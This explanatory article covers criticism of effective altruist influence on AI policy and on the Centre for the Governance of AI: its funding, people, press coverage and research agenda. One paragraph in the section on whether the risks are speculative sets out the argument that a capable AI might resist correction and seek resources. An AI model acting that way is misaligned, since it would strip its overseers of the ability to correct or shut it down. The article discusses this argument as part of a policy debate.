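# Criticism of effective altruist influence on AI policy and the Centre for the Governance of AI

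## What is GovAI, and what ties it to effective altruism?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research and training institute in London that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It began inside the University of Oxford and left in 2021. In 2023 and 2024, Politico and other outlets reported that researchers with ties to effective altruism, many of them funded by one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had gained influence over AI policy in Britain, the United States and the European Union. GovAI became part of the debate because Open Philanthropy is also its main funder and its staff and alumni have gone to work in government and AI companies. Some critics named GovAI, while others meant its alumni or only the network around it.

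Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Early members gave mostly to fight global poverty. Part of the movement has since prioritized preventing global catastrophes, often because of longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

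An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control. Critics often contrast these risks with harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. People can worry about extinction without belonging to the effective altruism movement. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, a summary of an early grant to GovAI's founder, cites a survey in which the median AI researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome that bad.

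Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles grant records. It has been open about wanting to affect policy. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, it said it meant to fund "practice and influence" as well as research.

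### Origin and work

GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it was founded ten years ago, but GovAI's website gives the year as 2018 and names Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, as founder. The dates probably differ because they count from different starting points. A research group on the global politics of AI started at Yale in 2016, a Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017, and the centre under its present name dates from 2018. Garfinkel's ten years match the start of the Yale group, of which he was a founding member.

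GovAI's home at Oxford was the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. GovAI left because Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and the university would not let him hold both positions. GovAI explained this in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, an announcement addressed to "the EA community". It added that its team had already considered a nonprofit that would support the "longtermist AI governance community" with less administration than a university imposes.

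After GovAI left Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, became its fiscal sponsor, taking legal responsibility for a project that had no charitable status of its own. The two also had offices in the same building. Effective Ventures, the umbrella body that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later appears as the sponsor. GovAI described itself in that period as under the authority of the Effective Ventures trustees, though it ran its affairs apart from their other projects. GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, which puts the final separation in 2024. For roughly three years, then, GovAI was tied to effective altruism by legal control as well as shared donors.

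GovAI publishes research, on subjects from bioterrorism to AI's effect on jobs, and trains people to work in AI governance. The training has grown large relative to the institute, which ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from around 30, and spent $11.9 million that year, almost double the year before. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. GovAI took 81 of them by one count in its annual report and 74 by another. It also supported 15 research scholars on one-year posts. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

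### Money

Open Philanthropy funded this line of research before GovAI had its name. In July 2017 it awarded $299,320 for Dafoe's work, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. After Dafoe moved to Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £323,646, then about $430,000, to the university. The Future of Life Institute recommended $276,000 for his programme.

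The table lists the grants to GovAI itself. The 2023 award appears in the records at two sizes. Open Philanthropy at one point listed it as $1.5 million, noting that the amount had changed in March 2024. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* lists it as $3 million and notes a change in July 2024. Both figures describe the same grant at different times, so adding them together would count the first $1.5 million twice. The table omits a May 2025 award, which Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* mentions without giving an amount.

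| Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support, for visits by three researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Research and training, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | Workshop on computing power | Longterm Wiki |
| 2022 or 2023 | $19,200 | Research assistant | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support, as amended in July 2024 | Good Ventures |
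| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | General support, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants | Good Ventures |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Building the field of AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
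| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | Research and training | Good Ventures |

These awards total about $15.8 million. The three dated 2025 come to $6.2 million, a little over half of what GovAI spent that year. That is not the share of the 2025 budget that Open Philanthropy covered, because both November 2024 grants were meant to last into 2025 and beyond, some of the 2025 money may be for later years, and the May grant would raise the total by an unknown amount. However, GovAI states in its conflict-of-interest policy that most of its funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy.

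The early grants also passed through the movement's institutions. The 2020 money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risks. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The December 2021 grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism.

GovAI's other donors have given much less than Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund a little more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy's share of the money from those three was roughly four-fifths. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* records a 2025 grant of up to $756,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype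 who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund; $696,000 of it involved a matching pledge. GovAI has also named the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Waking Up Foundation and Longview Philanthropy as funders. Individuals can give through Giving What We Can, and Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Support work to ensure that artificial intelligence is used safely* appeals for donations to GovAI.

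GovAI's main funder and several smaller ones come from the effective altruism movement or groups close to it, so GovAI depends on that community for money. Grant records can't show whether the money changed what GovAI's researchers concluded.

### People

GovAI's *Team* page lists four directors, and their links differ a good deal.

Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, examined a proposal for Open Philanthropy as the grant investigator for *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, a grant of $1,536,222 made in May 2017. She and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until November 2023. McCauley was also a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge and earlier ran the university's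 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which ties him more to the subject than to effective altruism. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, was a GovAI affiliate and wrote papers with Dafoe. None of these posts is evidence that a person considers themselves an effective altruist.

Toby Ord helped found effective altruism. GovAI's annual report for 2025 lists him as a director and as a board member of its British subsidiary, but he is no longer on the list of directors.

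The first advisory board, formed when GovAI left Oxford, had closer ties to the funder and the AI industry than the current board does. Its members were Ord, Toner, McCauley, Dafoe (by then at DeepMind) and Ajeya Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy). No current director works for an AI company or for Open Philanthropy. Of GovAI's roughly 25 affiliates, however, four work at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, and another runs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI. Affiliates have no formal power over GovAI, so their links matter less than those of board members.

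### What GovAI has said about its independence

When GovAI became a nonprofit, it published a short statement on funding. It named its funders, said it did "not currently" take money from private companies, and promised to refuse any gift it believed might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

A commenter writing as "ofer" under GovAI's announcement welcomed this but raised two objections. First, the word "currently" did not commit GovAI to refusing company money later, and the mere possibility of such money could already make researchers careful about what they write. Second, the promise to refuse compromising gifts was weaker than it looked because GovAI would decide which gifts were compromising. That would often be unclear, and the people deciding would be tempted to accept the money. The commenter suggested a lasting policy against company funding, and perhaps a rule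 that money from outside effective altruism should need the consent of every board member.

That last suggestion implies that only money from outside the movement is suspect, but the press criticism that came later was about the movement's own money.

The same commenter had also worried that an institute co-led by a DeepMind employee could hardly be neutral about regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that its policy work had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It expected to have people step aside from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, and to build a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia held a majority. Dafoe nonetheless later chaired the advisory board while working at DeepMind.

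GovAI's later conflict-of-interest policy addresses part of this. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must withdraw from the decision, and those with a strong conflict must also not share their opinions. The ban on company money now covers all "for-profit organisations", which settles the commenter's question about whether "private companies" included publicly listed ones. But the policy still contains the word "currently", and GovAI still decides for itself which gifts are compromising. The policy also predates GovAI's full independence, since it describes the Effective Ventures sponsorship as current.

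FAR.AI, another AI safety research institute, has a firmer rule. It states in *We are committed to transparency* that income from for-profit AI developers may not exceed 10 per cent of its yearly revenue. This is more permissive than refusing such income altogether, but it gives outsiders a figure to check the accounts against.

GovAI seems to have kept its word, judging by its own reports, which name only philanthropic funders for 2025. Its disclosure has had one gap, involving a donor who gave through an organisation called Effective Giving. Garfinkel thanked the donor in the 2021 annual report, and GovAI removed a name from the report after learning that the donor wished to stay anonymous. When asked, GovAI said only that the donor was a not-for-profit organisation with funding from outside the AI industry. GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy does not limit how much of its income may come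 from one philanthropic source.

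## What did the press report, and where does GovAI appear?

In 2023, journalists covering effective altruism and AI policy wrote mostly about other organisations that share GovAI's main funder. GovAI is connected to the story through its people, several of whom have held posts in the governments concerned. The evidence for those links comes largely from GovAI's own reports and government announcements.

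### Britain

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and prepared to host the first international AI Safety Summit. Laurie Clarke wrote about Sunak's AI plans in Politico on 14 September 2023. Byline Times, a British newspaper, later cited the article for concerns about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" and about the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group that was one of the government's partners for the summit. Byline Times did not mention GovAI when it cited the article, but Clarke may have done so.

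On 30 October 2023, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation of the Taskforce's members by The Citizens, a journalism non-profit. The article claimed that private interests and effective altruism were drawing the Taskforce away from the harms AI already causes. Its evidence concerned four people, only two of whom had ties to effective altruism.

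The other two had ties to industry. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, founded an institute in Montreal to which Google had committed $10 million since 2016.

David Krueger, one of the Taskforce's two expert researchers, had received five grants worth $2.34 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders close to the movement. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about that sum, while The Citizens had called it "funding". The difference matters because research grants usually pay for staff and students. Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, he was advising the foundation and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky.

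Some of these ties are close, and DSIT did not answer questions about them. The Citizens attributed the summit's agenda to these ties, but it did not name GovAI or produce a document or witness to show how anyone had set the agenda.

### The United States

Brendan Bordelon's Politico article of 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, is mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon, a nonprofit, places technology experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks and pays their salaries, which a 1970 law permits. According to Bordelon, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows.

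More than a dozen fellows were working on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Bordelon claimed that this network was turning Washington's attention towards long-term risks, which might benefit AI companies with ties to the funder.

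There was less evidence of what the fellows did. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor law.

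Bordelon had better evidence of an attempt by someone at RAND to change government policy. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank more than $15 million in 2023. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Bordelon calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a philanthropic network. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that the proposal was not yet final and that funders have no say in RAND's recommendations.

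The October article does not mention GovAI, but it does mention think tanks whose staff had ties to GovAI. Helen Toner, then on GovAI's advisory board, worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. Bordelon also mentions Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who co-wrote a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs* with GovAI's Markus Anderljung.

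In December 2023 Bordelon made a broader claim in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, writing that effective altruists were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. He reported that RAND had played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI that October. Much of the rest came from interviews, some of them anonymous. One biosecurity researcher he interviewed spoke of "an epic infiltration". A good deal of the article describes how effective altruists live and talk, which has little bearing on whether they changed a law.

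In one interview, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that to win future Open Philanthropy grants, her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant from the foundation. Connell's account concerns a different grantee in a different field, so it shows at most that such pressure is possible at GovAI.

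The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* later extended the theme to Christiano's appointment at the US AI Safety Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the US differ so much in their media and politics that this gap can't show what effect one foundation's grants had.

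### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a March article for the regulatory news service MLex, that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. Bertuzzi was concerned that a focus on catastrophe was gaining ground there over an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, just as core parts of the AI Act neared enforcement. The article's public summary gives no count of the officials and does not mention GovAI. Some GovAI alumni have joined the AI Office, but it is unclear whether they are among the officials Bertuzzi meant.

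| Article | Subject | Is GovAI named? | Nearest link to GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke in Politico, September 2023 | Sunak's AI plans | Unclear; Byline Times does not say so | None reported |
| Bordelon in Politico, October 2023 | Horizon fellows, RAND and other think tanks | No | Shared funder; a board member at one of the think tanks |
| Byline Times, October 2023 | Four people on the British Taskforce | No | Krueger later wrote a paper with GovAI staff |
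| Bordelon in Politico, December 2023 | Effective altruists in Washington | Not among the main examples | Shared funder; a GovAI researcher later joined RAND |
| Bertuzzi in MLex, March 2026 | Officials in the EU's AI Office | Not in the public summary | Alumni have joined the office |

The links to GovAI are mostly indirect, and these articles are not reporting on GovAI itself. They do give a reason to look at where its people have worked.

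### Where GovAI's people went

Jade Leung has held the most senior posts. She helped found GovAI and led it as head of research and partnerships while it was at Oxford, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, and then became governance lead at OpenAI. In October 2023 she joined the Taskforce, which became Britain's AI Safety Institute and is now called the AI Security Institute. The AI Safety Institute (2024) announced in May 2024 that she was its chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

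Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new roles as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. This taskforce, launched in 2026 to lead the government's overall AI strategy, is separate from the one The Citizens investigated.

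Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, went on secondment to the Cabinet Office, where he advised on how Britain should regulate AI. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* gives no date for the secondment. In 2024 he became a vice-chair for the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The vice-chair post matters more for judging GovAI than Leung's posts do, because it involved drafting rules for AI companies and Anderljung held it while working for GovAI, whereas Leung had moved to OpenAI before she entered government.

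GovAI has also lent staff to governments. In 2023 it wrote memos for British policymakers, spoke at the summit and seconded people to DSIT, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). The following year it had staff on secondment at DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Of GovAI's activities, these secondments look most like the Horizon fellowships, because GovAI has the same main funder as Horizon and was supplying people to a department that makes AI policy. The annual report describes the help to DSIT only as "implementation capacity", so it is unclear what the staff worked on or who paid them.

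The fellowships are a wider route into government. GovAI took 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023, 36 in 2024 and a larger group in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists DSIT, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, RAND, the Future of Life Institute and Google DeepMind among the places where that year's fellows went. In GovAI's first full survey of alumni, respondents, who had reason to be grateful for the fellowship, guessed on average that it had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by half.

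According to GovAI's report for 2025, about 60 per cent of alumni were in longer-term AI governance jobs. That figure combines jobs in governments, think tanks and companies, so it does not show how many alumni make or advise on public policy. Most of the others were studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including broader AI safety work.

GovAI's alumni have gone to different sides of the debate. Former fellows have worked at the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the large AI companies. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists the conservative Heritage Foundation among the places where its alumni, affiliates and staff have experience, along with the National Security Council, the Senate, OpenAI and Anthropic. That list is meant to attract applicants, and it may include jobs people held before they came to GovAI.

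Many of these moves happened too late for the 2023 articles to cover. Before September of that year, Leung had gone to OpenAI, and Anne le Roux, who helped set up the independent GovAI, had left to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Leung entered government between Clarke's article and the summit. Her promotions, Anderljung's work on the EU code and the 2024 fellows' jobs at the AI Office all came later, as did the move to RAND by Lennart Heim, a specialist in the regulation of computing power. GovAI's absence from the early coverage is therefore weak evidence about its position today.

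### The conflict-of-interest charge

The conflict-of-interest concerns in Bordelon's October article were about Horizon. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows in Congress should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on matters where their backers could gain. He thought both were happening, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those ties included the 2017 grant to OpenAI, Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, a foundation officer's seat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president.

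David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to paying fellows through Horizon, which looked to him like a way of hiding where they came from. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a foundation that only seemed independent.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. The OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and gave the foundation no shares. The officer on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about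 AI risk. He and Levine pointed out that other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

These replies answer the suspicion of personal profit fairly well. They answer Stretton's first point less well, since a funder can have a policy interest without making money from it, and Open Philanthropy has said openly that it wants to influence policy. The claim about screening is also weaker than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from the foundation.

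His strongest argument was that governments should have their own experts, partly so that company lobbyists don't overpower them. He hoped that one day they would not need fellowships like his. Britain also lacked in-house experts. When Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed a single AI researcher. The UK government said that year that it was hiring outside experts "at start-up speed" because it needed to be able to deal with frontier AI. By May 2024 the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

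The shortage explains why governments turned to outsiders, but not why so many of them came from one network. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Bordelon for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that many people in technology disagree with the movement but lack the money and organisations to make their case. If he is right, the remedy is more public staff, or more funders with different views. Barring people whom Open Philanthropy has supported would leave the government offices with fewer staff.

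Alumni employed by a government pose less of a problem than Horizon fellows, because the funder no longer pays their salaries. Stretton's rule fits GovAI's secondments better. The obvious safeguard for secondments would be to publish who pays each person and what they work on.

GovAI does not appear to have replied directly to this coverage. In his review of the year in GovAI's report for 2023, Ben Garfinkel does not mention the articles, but he makes the same case about staffing as Zwetsloot did. GovAI also said in that report that it wanted a wider range of donors to make the organisation more resilient.

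### Why a post is not proof of influence

Showing that someone influenced a decision requires evidence that they worked on it, that they pushed for something, and that the outcome would have been different without them. The press reports rarely show more than the first. In some cases they don't show even that, as with the Commerce Committee fellow who spent most of the time on semiconductors.

Politicians' existing concerns can also influence which advisers they choose. A prime minister who already worries about dangerous AI will look for advisers who have studied it, and in 2023 many such people had spent time at institutions that Open Philanthropy funded. Blumenthal's interest in licensing could have come from his fellow, from RAND or from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was publicly urging Congress to adopt it.

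There is some evidence that these posts matter. Luke Muehlhauser, who has run Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks came from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples of progress included the AI safety institutes and the draft EU code. GovAI told its supporters that Heim's research "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK". GovAI and its funder make stronger claims about this influence than the journalists did, but both organizations have reason to present their work as effective.

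It is hard to tell from Leung's career how much effective altruism influenced policy. British ministers credit her with building up the AI Security Institute, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. If that is accurate, she had real influence. But two of those three achievements have little to do with existential risk, and by then she had worked for an AI company and spent years in government. Anderljung's work on the EU code would be easier to assess because it produced a text. Comparing the drafts with his proposals and those of the other chairs could show what he changed.

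## Did GovAI put existential risk ahead of present harms?

Critics of effective altruism's role in AI policy say that existential risks from AI are speculative and that focusing on them draws attention away from present harms. The main critics did not name GovAI, so whether its own agenda is too narrow is a separate question. The two academics Politico interviewed were talking about Open Philanthropy's network. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how algorithms affect society, was writing about longtermism and AI companies.

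### Are the risks speculative?

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the network's fixation on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He asked what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone could be.

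The answers depend on the kind of catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Raji and Venkatasubramanian's objection fits the second kind better. The usual argument for that kind of risk is that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources, so a capable system with slightly wrong goals might resist correction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of that argument and concludes that the case for existential risk must be stronger to justify the policy interest it attracts. The risk could still be real even if the current arguments for it are inadequate.

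Misuse is easier to study. GovAI's Luca Righetti co-wrote a 2025 forecasting study on AI and epidemics. According to GovAI, the study found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. This makes the risk harder to dismiss as science fiction than it was in 2023, although we cannot infer from a model's capabilities how many people will attempt an attack.

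AlgorithmWatch objects mainly to the way longtermists weigh existential risks. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that multiplying a small probability by a vast number of future people lets extinction outweigh everything else. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion future lives has an expected value of ten million lives, which hardly any present cause can match. They add that the probabilities are personal judgments gathered by polling experts, not measured frequencies like that of a coin landing heads. The paper's closest connection to GovAI is that one of the surveys it cites is by GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, and colleagues.

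Concern about catastrophe doesn't have to depend on that arithmetic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, appeals to the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

Righetti's 2025 report on bioterrorism for GovAI likewise does not appeal to the interests of future generations. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. At about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, that would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Such an epidemic would be a catastrophe, but far short of extinction. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about false precision still partly applies,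 because the eleven outside reviewers gave similar middle estimates but were all very uncertain.

### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Raji feared that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian said Congress has a short attention span for technology, so there may be only "one shot" before lawmakers turn to something else.

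Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for RAND, replied that analysts "can, and should," discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. This is true of analysts, but it doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian, who was talking about legislators. The Senate can't find time for a second AI bill as easily as a think tank can hire another researcher to study bias.

Loi and colleagues accept that work on near-term and long-term risks could in theory inform each other, but think this stops once people treat extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now. Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that AI executives have found a new way to fend off regulation. In his account, they talk about the end of civilization to make current problems look small, whereas tobacco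 companies asked for more evidence that smoking was harmful. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later and then, he writes, pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but he has no direct evidence of the executives' motives or of what changed von der Leyen's mind. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this strategy would be risky for a company, since frightened politicians may well regulate more.

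Several studies bear on whether attention to one kind of AI risk reduces attention to the other. The most direct is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested public opinion in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than their concern about existential risk throughout.

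One result did suggest distraction. In the second survey, people who had read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third survey found no drop. The experiment is good evidence that a few headlines do not distract the public, but it doesn't show what happens to a Senate committee's agenda.

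Evidence about governments is more mixed:

- *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by AI committees in US states. 44% discussed misinformation, and none gave attention to AI pursuing its own goals.
- President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, as Swoboda and colleagues note. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.
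- The House of Lords considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.
- Britain's 2023 summit fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

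Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. They excuse the summit because, they say, international meetings naturally deal with global dangers. They are not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. However, their examples are easy to check.

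The press doesn't seem to have lost interest in present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage emphasizes tangible problems such as misinformation and economic damage more than academic research does.

So public opinion, news coverage and state policy show little sign that concern about existential risk has crowded out present harms. Venkatasubramanian's claim about Congress is largely untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, also treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

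### What has GovAI worked on?

While GovAI was still at Oxford, its *About us* page described its focus as the political challenges of "transformative AI", meaning systems whose long-term effects might rival those of the industrial revolution. GovAI now describes its central focus as threats to security from general-purpose AI, including both current risks and "more extreme" future ones. It also says that it supports research on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable companies, and that many of AI's risks call for overlapping solutions. Some of its papers discuss such solutions. For example, a system for outsiders to report flaws in AI models could catch biased models as well as dangerous ones.

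GovAI's publication lists are better evidence of its priorities than its descriptions of itself. The table covers the 37 publications in its report for 2023, which runs to March 2024, and the 28 in its report for 2025. It counts each publication once, under the main subject suggested by its title and any summary in the reports. The earlier list is more relevant to the press criticism of 2023.

| Main subject | January 2023 to March 2024 | 2025 |
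|---|---|---|
| How companies manage risk and release models | 10 | 4 |
| Computing power | 8 | 3 |
| Regulation and international rules | 6 | 4 |
| Jobs and the economy | 5 | 3 |
| Misuse and dangerous capabilities | 3 | 3 |
| AI agents | 1 | 7 |
| Opinions of the public and officials | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 28 |

Some of these choices are debatable. A paper on labelling the activity of AI agents under the EU's AI Act is listed under agents but could go under regulation, and a paper on testing models for extreme risks could go under company practice. The count also gives a paper with 44 authors, only a few of them from GovAI, the same weight as a long report by one staff member.

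In the earlier period, 27 of the 37 publications were about company practices, computing power, regulation or dangerous capabilities, compared with 14 of 28 in 2025. This supports GovAI's statement that its research covered a wider range in 2025 than before. The three papers GovAI highlighted in the earlier report were all about advanced models, while the five it highlighted for 2025 included one each on public opinion, companies' exposure to language models and the cost of data centres.

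Most of the widening came from work on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods. Economics did not grow as a share of the main list, though half of the eight shorter pieces GovAI listed for 2025 were about jobs or sharing the gains from AI. The economics work depended heavily on one person in each period. Anton Korinek, an economist, wrote or co-wrote all five of the earlier papers, and Sam Manning, whom GovAI hired as its first staff researcher on labour automation, contributed to all three of the later ones. Korinek also represented this side of GovAI's work in Washington in 2023, when he gave evidence to the Senate's AI Insight Forum about the labour market rather than extinction.

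The harms that Raji listed hardly appear in the 65 titles. None mentions bias, misinformation or copyright, and the one that mentions privacy belongs to a paper about using privacy technology to help govern AI. No title mentions extinction or existential risk either. Five titles in the earlier list refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental tasks, but no 2025 title does.

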